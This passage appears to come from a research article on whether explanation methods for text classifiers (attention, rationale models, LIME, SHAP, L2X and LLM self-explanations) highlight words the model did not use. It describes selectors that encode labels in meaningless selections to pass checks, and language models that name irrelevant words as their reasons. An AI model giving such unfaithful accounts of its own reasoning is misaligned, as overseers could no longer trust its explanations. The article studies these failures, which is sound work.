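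The design establishes that the classifier relied on the correlating articles as a group, but the accuracy does not show that every correlating article was necessary. All the articles in one half are the same word, so a single one is enough to identify the label.

### Where the attention went

The first classifier in the experiment has an attention layer on top of a network that reads the review in both directions. Zhou and colleagues began with an easier dataset, in which every article in the review depends on the label. They trained 11 networks on each dataset and added up the attention on each group of words. The table compares each group's share of the words with its average share of the attention, and the last column gives the standard deviation over the 11 networks. The rest of the attention went to words other than articles.

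| Dataset | Group of articles | Share of all words | Average share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles correlate | all | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| CN | correlating (first half) | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| CN | non-correlating (second half) | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| NC | correlating (second half) | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| NC | non-correlating (first half) | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |

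Even on the easy dataset, where only the articles could predict the label, the articles received barely more attention than their number would suggest. A heat map of these weights would mostly highlight words that could not help predict the label. In the two reviews that Zhou and colleagues plot, an article at best has a higher weight than its neighbours, and words elsewhere in the review have higher weights still.

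On NC, both kinds of article got about the same amount of attention. An average correlating article got about 3.2 times as much as an average word, and an average non-correlating one about 3.1 times as much.

The CN figures look better, but mostly because of one network. The first network that Zhou and colleagues trained on CN put its attention exclusively on the correlating articles, but the pattern did not persist when they trained ten more. The mean was 15.9 with a standard deviation of 25.7, about what one would get if one network gave the correlating articles 95% of its attention and the other ten gave them around 8%. If the researchers had stopped after the first run, they could have published a heat map that made attention look like a reliable explanation. They could not have detected the problem from accuracy, because all 11 networks were equally good at the task.

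Some of the attention on non-correlating articles may have helped the network, since the vectors at those positions can contain information about the correlating articles. The heat map would still mislead a reader about which words mattered to the classification.

### What the rationale models selected

Rationale models should do better, because their classifier receives only the selected words. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds. In the reinforcement learning (RL) model, which originated with Lei and colleagues, the selector either selects or rejects each word. In the continuous relaxation (CR) model, the selector gives each word a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the word's embedding by it. A word therefore counts as selected if its number is above zero.

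They changed how both models control the length of the rationale. Instead of charging for every selected word, they set a target and penalised any distance from it, in either direction:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,\left|\frac{\text{words selected}}{\text{all words}}-\text{target}\right|$$

The two word counts cover a whole batch of reviews, so a model can select more words in one review and fewer in another. This made training much more stable, especially for the RL model. The researchers also dropped the penalty for scattered words, since articles are naturally scattered.

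On the dataset where every article correlates with the label, with targets from 7% to 15%, every model except the CR model with the lowest target selected close to the best possible set of words. That model tended to select the first few words of every review, whatever they were, along with some of the articles. It was still over 97% accurate, a level it could reach with a single article per review.

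On CN and NC the targets were 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Both kinds of model selected the right type of word, since their rationales consisted almost entirely of articles. But they missed some articles that correlated with the label and selected others that didn't. This error was worse in the RL model, whose precision was markedly below the best possible value.

That best possible value is itself often low. Only about 4% of the words are correlating articles, so a model that has to select 9% must fill more than half of its rationale with something else. Its precision cannot exceed 4/9, or 44%:

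| Target | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 75% |
| 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 7% | 57% | 100% |
| 9% | 44% | 100% |

At the highest target, a selector could take every article. Articles are 7.9% of all words, about half of them correlate with the label, and no selection of that size could have higher precision. The six highlighted articles in the review make up 8.6% of its 70 tokens. If the model's target was 9%, it required roughly three false highlights, so the three in this review were not errors by the standard the selector was trained on.

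The target can't fully explain the models' selections, though. Zhou and colleagues also show the CN version of this review, in which only the three articles in the first half are useful. With the same target, the RL model selected all six articles, while the CR model selected only the three useful ones. A target also can't explain why a model would leave out an article that correlates with the label while selecting one that doesn't.

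### Why a selector picks useless words

The usual training loss has no term for whether the classifier needed a selected word. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes the common set-up, in which the selector and the classifier are trained together to minimise prediction error. Once the classifier has learned to ignore a word, adding that word to the rationale does not change the error. Whether the word stays in the rationale then depends on the other terms in the loss.

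In a 100-word review with four correlating articles and a target of 9%, a selector that picks only those four falls five percentage points short and incurs a penalty of $0.05\lambda$. If it adds five words that the classifier ignores, the prediction stays the same and the penalty disappears, so the rationale with the lowest loss contains five useless words. A widely used version of this target, also used in the 2025 work on false correlations below, penalises every text whose rationale is longer or shorter than a set share of the text.

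The original penalty used by Lei and colleagues adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected word, which discourages selecting useless words, and $\lambda_2$ for every switch between selected and unselected words. Suppose the selector marks "ruined" and "taste" in the phrase "ruined the taste". Marking "the" as well adds $\lambda_1$ but removes two switches, so it lowers the total penalty whenever $\lambda_1$ is less than $2\lambda_2$. Zhou and colleagues had removed the switch term, so it played no part in their results, but it would put function words into rationales for ordinary reviews even if training worked perfectly.

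Fixing the number of features has the same effect as setting a target. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested the method L2X on artificial data in which either three or five of 11 features mattered, depending on the value of one of them. L2X must select the same number of features every time, and accuracy was highest with four. When only three features mattered, at least one of the four it selected had to be wrong. Overall, 22% of the features L2X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, a method that can vary the number.

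Training noise adds errors that no target requires. A yes-or-no choice has no derivative, so the RL model cannot learn by following gradients through the selection. Instead, it samples selections at random and makes those with a low loss more likely. If such a selection contains a non-correlating "the" next to a correlating "a", both become more likely, although only the "a" helped. This error would average out over very many trials, but training stops long before that. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is why the RL model did worse, and *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the same explanation.

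The extra selections were nearly all articles, whereas noise alone would have spread them over all kinds of words. This is probably because the rule "select articles" is easy to learn and already gives the classifier enough information to predict the label. To leave out the articles in one half, the selector would also have to track its position in the review, for little or no benefit.

Zheng and colleagues found that rationales are also fragile on ordinary film reviews. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "piece" with "slice", and looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for a CR model and in 22.6% for an RL model. In the CR model, over 70% of the changes were at words other than the replaced one, and determiners and prepositions were especially unstable. If replacing a noun with a synonym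 adds or removes a "the" elsewhere in the rationale, the classifier probably didn't need that "the".

### When the selection is a code

The opposite problem, in which the selector uses meaningless words to signal the label to the classifier, is more serious. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration and gives a simple example. The selector predicts the label from the whole text, then selects only the first word if the label is negative and only the last word if it is positive. The classifier can then be perfectly accurate by checking which end of the text the word came from.

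The rationale is then short and sufficient for the prediction, as the training objective requires, but it explains nothing, because the words that decided the label are the ones the selector read and did not pass on. Unselected words can still influence the prediction by changing what the selector picks, since the selector reads every word. The guarantee people often cite, that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, holds only for the classifier.

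Whether a highlighted word was "used" now depends on which part of the model you mean. If the code is a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, the classifier depends entirely on the full stop it receives. But the model as a whole ignores that full stop, because if it were deleted from the review, the selector would pick another one and the prediction would stay the same. Changing "wonderful" to "awful" would change the prediction, because the selector would then pick a comma.

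Yu and colleagues found signs of such codes in trained models. They gave the selector the label that another classifier had predicted from the full text, which makes a code easy to construct. They tested it on short passages about a beer's appearance, and the rationales averaged about eight words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the rationales and the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the remaining words.

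| Selection | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Model of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that knows the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector with a third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Using the words chosen by the selector that knew the label, the classifier reached 87.0% accuracy, nearly the same as the 87.1% possible with the full text. Yet removing those words from the passage did less damage than removing random words. Words with so little evidence in them could hardly have produced that accuracy unless they served as a code for the label.

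The third network in the last row is their remedy. It predicts the label from the unselected words, and the selector learns to make that difficult, so it can no longer leave the real evidence unselected. This pushes the selector to include more of the useful words, but only the limit on length removes useless ones.

The evidence for codes in the original model of Lei and colleagues is weaker. On a variant of the task, that model mostly selected colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Yu and colleagues suspect that it had divided the colours into two groups, one for each label, because most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour. Its accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. A private code that fits the training reviews and fails on others would explain the gap, but so would predictions based on the colours' actual meaning.

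Jethani and colleagues applied L2X to pictures of handwritten digits and allowed it to select a single pixel from each. The classifier was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but a picture has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so the position of the selected pixel can encode the digit. To confirm this, they trained a second classifier on random selections of pixels, so it couldn't learn a code. It got 11.4% right when given the pixels that L2X had selected, about the same as guessing.

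They also prove that the training objective favours codes. If the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal solution selects at most one feature per input. Text classifiers easily meet the second condition, since a review has many more words than there are labels. Their remedy is to train the classifier on random selections and have the selector work with that classifier. On the digits, this method reached 93.8%, and 86.7% with the independent classifier. However, on the artificial data described above, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant. INVASE, which trains both parts together, had 1.3% there but usually missed the feature that decided which of the others mattered.

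An independent classifier will not detect a code made of sensible words. Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that predicts a label, then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. These words would look very reasonable, but they would only illustrate a prediction already made by a network that nobody understands. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tried something similar on film reviews, selecting words that tend to go with the predicted label and using no other information from the classifier. With ten words per review, these selections scored 83.7% accuracy on the check of Jethani and colleagues, which did not flag them as a code.

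Another remedy is to change what fills the gaps left by unselected features. In most of these models the classifier receives a zero for each gap, and the pattern of zeros can itself reveal the label. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) imagine a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. A selector could blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the classifier would learn that a blank means sales. The explanation would then omit the temperature on those days, even though the sales depended on it. Their model fills the gaps with values drawn at random from the data, so that the classifier can't easily tell a gap from a real value. Strictly, this is safe only if the random values fit the rest of the input. For simplicity they draw each value separately, which doesn't guarantee a fit, but they found no codes in their experiments on tables, digits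 and gene data. Random replacement words in a text would be much easier to spot.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code can grow out of an accident early in training, without the selector first working out the label. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and all of them contain both full stops and commas, so the presence of either mark doesn't predict the label. An untrained selector happens to pick a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. The classifier sees only these selections. Since 60% of the full stops it sees come from positive reviews, it learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The selector now lowers the loss whenever it picks a full stop in a positive review or a comma in a negative one,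 so the 60% rises and the classifier becomes more confident.

The correlation holds only in the selections, not in the reviews themselves. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, the entire rationale for a positive verdict on a beer's appearance is a single full stop.

Liu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on reviews of a beer's aroma. They trained a selector only to pick 10% of the words, without regard to the label, and then trained a classifier on the resulting fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the first classifier did poorly on new reviews and may have memorised the fragments, while the second had never been trained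 on fragments and may have missed sentiment that was there.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained an "attacker", a second selector that picks words in a negative review that the classifier will call positive, and the reverse. If the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can succeed by selecting a full stop from a negative review. Against ordinary rationale models, the attacker succeeded very often. Some of these successes could be legitimate, because a negative review may contain real praise. So Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier to give a neutral answer to whatever the attacker selects. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. Accuracy on the appearance reviews rose slightly, from 86.3% to 87.7% when the rationale was about 20% of the text, so the classifier evidently did not need most of what the attacker had exploited.

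The rationales also matched the passages that people had marked more closely. In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.9 and 9.0 points higher than the ordinary model's. These scores measure plausibility, so they can't show that the classifier used each remaining word.

### Did the classifier ignore the extra articles?

Zhou and colleagues write that selecting non-correlating articles is arguably more misleading than selecting other useless words, because highlighting these articles suggests that they influenced the prediction "even though the classifier simply ignores them". They did not test whether the classifier ignores them. The design of a rationale model doesn't settle the question, since a selected word need not affect the prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model's predictions could depend on a feature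 that is independent of the label.

The accuracy does limit how much the non-correlating articles can have mattered. Every review in CN could equally well have come out with the other article in its second half, and its label would have been the same. If the model gives different labels to the two versions, it is wrong about one of them. So if swapping these articles changes the predicted label in a share $q$ of the reviews, the expected error rate is at least $q/2$. The models were wrong less than 3% of the time, which means that

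$$q < 2\times 3\% = 6\%$$

So for at least 94% of reviews, changing all the non-correlating articles together would not change the predicted label. This is good evidence that the classifier ignores those articles when predicting the label. The probability behind the label could still change, say from 0.99 to 0.90, and an explanation of that probability would correctly highlight the articles.

The limit also applies only to which article the classifier receives, not to whether it receives one. A selector could pick the non-correlating "the"s mainly in reviews with one of the labels, as in the example with the full stops, and the classifier could come to rely on their presence. Since the target applies to a whole batch, the selector could even pick more words for one label than for the other. Swapping "the" for "a" would then change nothing, because the classifier would be relying on the presence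 of an article, whichever one it was. Zhou and colleagues mention hidden messages of this sort and say that they did not identify any in their experiments.

Two edits to the rationale would show how, if at all, the classifier used the six articles. Keeping the selection fixed, one would change the three "the"s to "a", then blank them out, and compare the classifier's score with the original after each edit. If the score stays the same both times, the classifier did not use those words. If it changes only when they are blank, the classifier was responding to the selector's choice rather than to the word "the".

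Even if the classifier did ignore the three extra articles, it is debatable whether they are the most misleading words to highlight. Someone who sees six highlighted articles will correctly suspect that the classifier relies on articles, and will be wrong only about which ones. If the three extra words had been "citrus", "brewer" and "fresh", the same person might have believed that the classifier judges the beer. However, those words would look odd enough among three articles to raise doubts, while six articles look like a consistent pattern, which makes it harder to notice that only those in the second half count.

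## How often is an ignored word ranked as important?

The rate depends on the method, the classifier, the length of the text and the meaning of "ignored". Even one setting of a method can change it a lot. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained a classifier on online comments in which one inserted token decided the label. LIME ranked some other token first in 33% of cases when it used 100 altered copies of each comment, and almost never when it used 3,000.

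*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Words a beer classifier did not need

Many tests of explanation methods use very simple models or artificial data, or assume that an accurate classifier must be using sensible words. Camburu and colleagues wanted to use a neural network trained on real text and be able to say that certain words played no part in its predictions. They chose the rationale model of Lei and colleagues, in which a selector picks words and a classifier predicts from those words alone. They trained three of these models on beer reviews to predict ratings for appearance, aroma and palate on a scale from 0 to 1.

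Unselected words can still influence the score if the selector's choice of words encodes information about them. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that selects only "very" from "The movie was very good" and returns a score of 1. The word "good" influenced the score but was not selected. To detect such cases, they run the whole model again on the selected words alone and check whether the selector picks the same words. The model in the example fails this check because, given only "very", it selects nothing and returns a neutral score of 0.5.

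The proof that the check works is short. Let $S$ be the words that the selector picks from a review $x$, so that the model's score is

$$m(x)=\text{classifier}(\text{selector}(x))=\text{classifier}(S)$$

If the selector picks $S$ again when it receives only $S$, then

$$m(S)=\text{classifier}(\text{selector}(S))=\text{classifier}(S)=m(x)$$

Deleting all the unselected words at once therefore leaves the score exactly the same, and Camburu and colleagues conclude that these words contribute nothing.

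This meaning of "ignored" is looser than the one in the second section's deletion test, which requires that a word make no difference whichever other words remain. In the earlier toy review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", a selector that picks "very" and "good" passes the check, so "nice" counts as contributing nothing, although it would matter if "very good" were missing. SHAP averages over such cases and so gives "nice" more credit than "very", which would count as an error under the looser meaning.

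A selected word can also be useless, such as a "the" picked only to keep a phrase unbroken. Camburu and colleagues therefore deleted each selected word in turn and called it clearly relevant only if the score moved by at least 0.1, the smallest step between two ratings. They kept only reviews with at least one clearly relevant word, and these reviews usually had one or two. The other selected words could be useful or useless, so the test does not penalise a method for ranking them high or low.

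The evaluation used three measures of error: whether an unselected word is ranked first, whether any unselected word is ranked above a clearly relevant one, and how many unselected words are ranked above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word. For example, a method might rank the words of a review as "beer", "smooth", "the", "creamy", where only "smooth" and "creamy" are clearly relevant and "beer" and "the" are unselected. This ranking counts as an error on the first two measures and scores 2 on the third.

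| Aspect | Method | Unselected word first | At least one misranking | Average number of misranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| Appearance | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| Aroma | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| Aroma | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
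| Palate | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| Palate | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

All three methods did far better than chance. The average aroma review has 139 words, about 123 of them unselected, so a random ranking would put an unselected word first about 88% of the time. If each review had a single clearly relevant word, a random ranking would put at least one unselected word above it in 99% of reviews, and about 61 above it on average.

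Even so, LIME's top word for aroma was one the model did not need in about one review in seven. LIME misranked an average of 12.74 words per review, but only 32.08% of reviews had any misranked words, so those reviews averaged about 40 each. Highlighting the top ten words in such a review would often miss the clearly relevant word. SHAP misranked fewer words for aroma, about six per affected review.

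SHAP's average of 9.25 for palate must be a mistake. If only 9.20% of reviews had any misranking, that average would require about 100 misranked words in each of those reviews and a standard deviation of at least 29. The reported standard deviation is 9.70. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 0.925 is consistent with the other two numbers.

L2X did worse than SHAP on nearly every measure, even though the test suits L2X better because it looks for a small set of words that is sufficient for the prediction. Camburu and colleagues suspect that the fixed number of words L2X selects caused this. They set that number to the average number of words human annotators had marked, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate, but the models had selected only about 17, 11 and 9.

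None of the three measures counts the false marks in a highlight. A method that ranks the only clearly relevant word first and nine unselected words after it makes no error on any of the measures, even though the model did not need nine of the top ten words. The share of false marks in a ten-word highlight could therefore be much higher than the percentages in the table.

### The reviews that the test left out

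The check for codes removed 15.9% of the appearance reviews, 72.0% of the aroma reviews and 39.2% of the palate reviews. Camburu and colleagues then removed the reviews with no clearly relevant word, which were 73.2%, 58.0% and 66.5% of the rest. That left 20,508 appearance reviews, 7,621 aroma reviews and 16,494 palate reviews, or about 23%, 12% and 20% of the original collections.

Removing reviews without a clearly relevant word probably lowers the error rates, because a method's task is easier when one word moves the score by 0.1 than when twenty words each move it slightly. The effect of the check for codes is harder to guess. It removes reviews in which unselected words influence the score, but also harmless ones in which the selector only drops a "the" from the end of a phrase the second time. So for most beer reviews, nobody knows how often these methods rank an ignored word first.

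Some errors in the remaining reviews looked sensible. In one palate review, the selector picked only the word "gorgeous", so the model did not use "mouthfeel", even though that word would be a plausible reason for a palate rating. L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and "gorgeous" was not among its top 13 words. LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first.

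In an aroma review, LIME's top five tokens were "and", "maltiness", a comma, "flavour" and "malt". This looks much more like a mistake, but the selector could have picked an "and" to keep a phrase such as "strong flavour and aroma" in one piece, and the classifier could then have used that word.

### Does the rate carry over to transformers?

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. The closest experiment is by Bastings and colleagues, who added two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each label, and inserted them into some of the training texts so that the token always determined the label. They used film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

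They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in order. On test texts with an inserted token, both were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The inserted token must therefore have decided the label. The table shows how often each method ranked some other token first.

| Method | BERT: short reviews | BERT: long reviews | BERT: comments | LSTM: short reviews | LSTM: long reviews | LSTM: comments |
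|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 63% |
| Gradient times embedding | 71% | 41% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, 100 copies | 11% | 9% | 33% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding worked perfectly on the LSTM but failed about half the time on BERT. Using only the length of the gradient worked on BERT but failed on most comments with the LSTM. A method's low error rate on one kind of network is therefore no reason to expect a low rate on another. LIME made fewer mistakes on both networks when it used more copies, which is consistent with sampling error causing many of its mistakes.

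Integrated Gradients varied the most. Its error rate on BERT ranged from 1% to 84%, depending on the texts, the neutral starting point, and whether Bastings and colleagues explained the classifier's raw score or its probability.

The task also became harder when the label depended on two tokens together. On BERT with 3,000 copies, other words filled between 12% and 41% of the top two places in LIME's rankings, although LIME had been almost perfect with a single token.

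An error here means that the method ranked a less important word above the one that decided the label. The classifier didn't necessarily ignore the less important word, which could have slightly changed the label's probability without affecting the label itself.

### Irrelevant sentences in coding prompts

The error is much rarer when the features are whole sentences. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which divides a prompt into parts such as sentences or program statements. It removes different combinations of parts, measures how similar the language model's output remains to the original output, and computes Shapley values from the results. The scores for one prompt add up to 1.

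To test it, they had four language models either write code from a description or describe existing code. They inserted a nonsensical sentence into each prompt, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive", and kept only the prompts where this didn't change a single character of the model's output.

The inserted, irrelevant sentence received an average score between 0.010 and 0.049, depending on the model and the task, and its median score was 0 in all eight combinations. With random scoring, its average was between 0.161 and 0.194. Random scores average one divided by the number of parts, so the prompts must have had about five or six parts each. The highest average, 0.049, is a little over a quarter of an equal share.

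The filter removed most of the prompts. Depending on the model, it kept 127 to 395 of the 1,140 coding tasks and 159 to 284 of the 846 description tasks. It removed some because they had more than 12 parts, but in most of the others an irrelevant sentence must have changed the output, if only in its wording, so a positive score would have been correct.

A positive score isn't necessarily wrong for the remaining prompts either. The filter shows that the sentence changes nothing when the rest of the prompt is present, but FeatureSHAP also runs the model on incomplete prompts. A model that receives little except a sentence about zebras may well respond to it.

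In a harder version, Vitale and colleagues inserted a part of another prompt from the same collection, such as an instruction about a different program. FeatureSHAP's average scores for the inserted part were similar, between 0.009 and 0.035. The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini the prompt, its parts and the output, and asked it to score each part's importance. GPT-5-mini was not the model under study and could not run it, but its averages were between 0.014 and 0.031. FeatureSHAP scored the inserted part near zero more often than GPT-5-mini did, though in three of the eight combinations a few large errors made FeatureSHAP's average higher.

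GPT-5-mini's success points to a weakness of the test. The inserted parts didn't belong in the prompt, so a careful reader could spot them without knowing anything about how the model behaves. A method that scored parts only by how relevant they looked would do well on this test but fail on a palate classifier that relies on "gorgeous" and ignores "mouthfeel".

### Why sentences are easier than words

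Vitale and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values exactly because there were at most 12 parts, and so no more than $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations. A review of 139 words has about $7\times10^{41}$, so methods that score its words have to sample the combinations. An ignored word can then get weight by chance.

A long text also offers many more opportunities for error. Suppose each ignored feature has a 0.1% chance of outranking all the used ones, independently of the others. A prompt with one ignored sentence would then have an error 0.1% of the time. A review with 123 ignored words would have one about 12% of the time:

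$$1-0.999^{123}\approx 0.12$$

This is close to LIME's rate for aroma, so a method can be very reliable about each word and still often rank the wrong one first.

Removing a whole sentence usually changes the classifier's output more than removing a word, so it is easier to tell which sentences the classifier uses than which words. Even SHAP, the most accurate of the five methods that Carmichael and Scheirer tested, became less accurate as the number of features grew.

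Explanations that score large units are less detailed. If FeatureSHAP marks a sentence as important, every word in it appears important, including any "the" that had no effect.

### Words that language models name themselves

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two sizes of Tulu-2, a language model based on Llama 2, to label a text and then name the single most important word for that label. In a separate session, they replaced that word with a redaction mark and asked for the label again.

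The label changed in only 12.0% to 24.8% of cases, so at least three quarters of the words that the models named were not needed for the label. The models may still have used these words, because another word may have supported the same label, or the label's probability may have fallen but not enough to change the label.

It is fairer to compare the words the models named with the most influential word in each tweet. Doi and colleagues found that word by redacting each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal lowered the label's probability most. On 1,000 tweets, redacting it changed the label in 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. Redacting the word the model had named changed the label in 12.4% and 13.4% of cases. The tweets had only two possible labels, so if redacting any single word changes the label, redacting the most influential one does too.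 About a third of the tweets therefore had at least one word whose redaction changed the label, and the smaller and larger models named such a word in roughly 36% and 44% of those tweets.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the most influential word. The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the label.

| Texts | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 13B model, before | 13B model, after |
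|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Pairs of sentences | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| News headlines | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

Training helped in five of the six cases. For the larger model, the named words that most often passed the test on tweets included "not", "no", "don't" and "can't". A stopword filter would have hidden some of these.

A changed label in the redaction test does not prove that the model relied on the word's meaning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output. It also notes that a model can give different answers to the same input, though Doi and colleagues avoided this by switching off random choices in the model's output.

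Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, added a word to a text instead of removing one, then recorded whether the label changed and whether the model's written explanation mentioned the word. A mention of a word that did not change the label is a false positive. Across 75 language models, they found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful, so Tulu-2's results may be worse than those of current models.

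Inserted words rarely change the label, so a large share of the words in a model's explanations can be false positives. Suppose 5% of inserted words change the label, and the explanations mention 60% of those but only 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 inserted words, the explanations correctly mention 30 and wrongly mention 190, so 86% of the mentioned words made no difference to the label.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between whether an inserted word changed a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned that word. Before training, the correlation was near zero, so the models mentioned influential words about as often as the rest. The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning the words that had changed the answer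 and leaving out the others, and the correlation rose to as much as 0.664. If half of the inserted words matter and the model mentions half of them, a correlation of 0.664 means that about 17% of the mentioned words had no influence on the answer.

Mentioning a word is a weaker claim than highlighting it, because an explanation may repeat part of the text without presenting it as a reason. It is more direct to ask a model whether its answer would change if part of the input were missing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to make such predictions and found that a model learned to predict changes in its own answers better than a different model learned to predict them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also has a model name five decisive words and then redacts them, but the words come from the written explanation rather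 than the input.

### The rates side by side

The table below adds three results from earlier sections. The definition of "ignored" differs between studies, so a lower percentage does not by itself mean a better method.

| Study | Model | Meaning of "ignored" | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | Rationale models, beer reviews | Deleting all such words at once leaves the score the same | An ignored word comes first | LIME 2.9–14.8%, SHAP 2.7–4.7%, L2X 6.6–13.0% (chance: about 88%) |
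| Camburu and colleagues | Rationale models, beer reviews | Deleting all such words at once leaves the score the same | An ignored word comes above a clearly relevant one | 9.2–32.1% (chance: about 99%) |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT with one inserted token | The word does not decide the label | Such a word comes first | LIME with 3,000 copies 0–2%, gradient times embedding 41–71% |
| Vitale and colleagues | Four language models, coding tasks | Adding the nonsensical sentence leaves the output identical | Its average share of the credit | 1.0–4.9% (random scores: 16–19%) |
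| Doi and colleagues | Tulu-2 before training | Redacting the word leaves the label the same | The model names such a word as most important | 75–88% |
| Jethani and colleagues | L2X, artificial data | The feature is irrelevant to the label | Share of the selected features | 22% |
| Katakam | Neural networks, artificial data | The feature is unrelated to the label, though the network may use it | Share of LIME's credit | 17% to over 60% |
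| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Image classifier with an unseen band | The pixels cannot affect the output | Share of Grad-CAM's squared brightness | About 5% |

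## What do readers conclude from a highlighted word that did nothing?

A false highlight does little harm unless readers believe it. No published study seems to have tested directly whether people think a highlighted "the" affected the decision when the classifier ignored it. The claim that they do rests on an argument about how people read highlights, and on experiments that each test part of that argument.

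The argument is that because the tool presents the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision, readers assume each one mattered. When "the" is highlighted, they take it for a cause and expect that a different word in its place could have changed the result.

Sarpong and Commey explain that a causal effect is the change in the prediction when somebody intervenes on a feature, while most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen comparison. A heat map looks the same whether it shows causal effects or associations, and Sarpong and Commey call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

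### Who marked this word, and why?

People understand behaviour partly through the intentions they see behind it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applies this idea from social science to highlights. It distinguishes causal attribution, an account of the events that led to a decision, from social attribution, the intention that an observer ascribes to whoever made it. Observers ascribe intentions even where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, people described animated shapes as having emotions and purposes.

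Jacovi and Goldberg think readers interpret a highlight as if a person had made it. A person might highlight a text to summarize its important parts before making a decision, or to show the evidence for a decision already made. Nobody with either purpose would highlight a lone "the" that didn't matter to the decision, so a reader who assumes one of these purposes will conclude that the "the" did matter.

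Readers are less likely to assume that a highlighted "the" mattered when it is part of a longer highlighted phrase. Most would understand that someone who underlines "ruined the taste" includes "the" to keep the phrase whole. But all six highlighted articles in the beer review stand alone, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

A word may be highlighted for a reason very different from the one a reader imagines, such as sampling error in LIME or a target length in a rationale model. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a rationale model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, its predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the rationale model's own classifier used the positions, but few readers would consider that possibility.

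One proposal is for the classifier to decide on the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the classifier to the same decision, so the selected words are evidence for it, as readers expect. However, this is guaranteed only for the selection as a whole. The selection could still include an ignored "the", because adding such a word leaves the decision unchanged.

### A false mark that looks like a true one

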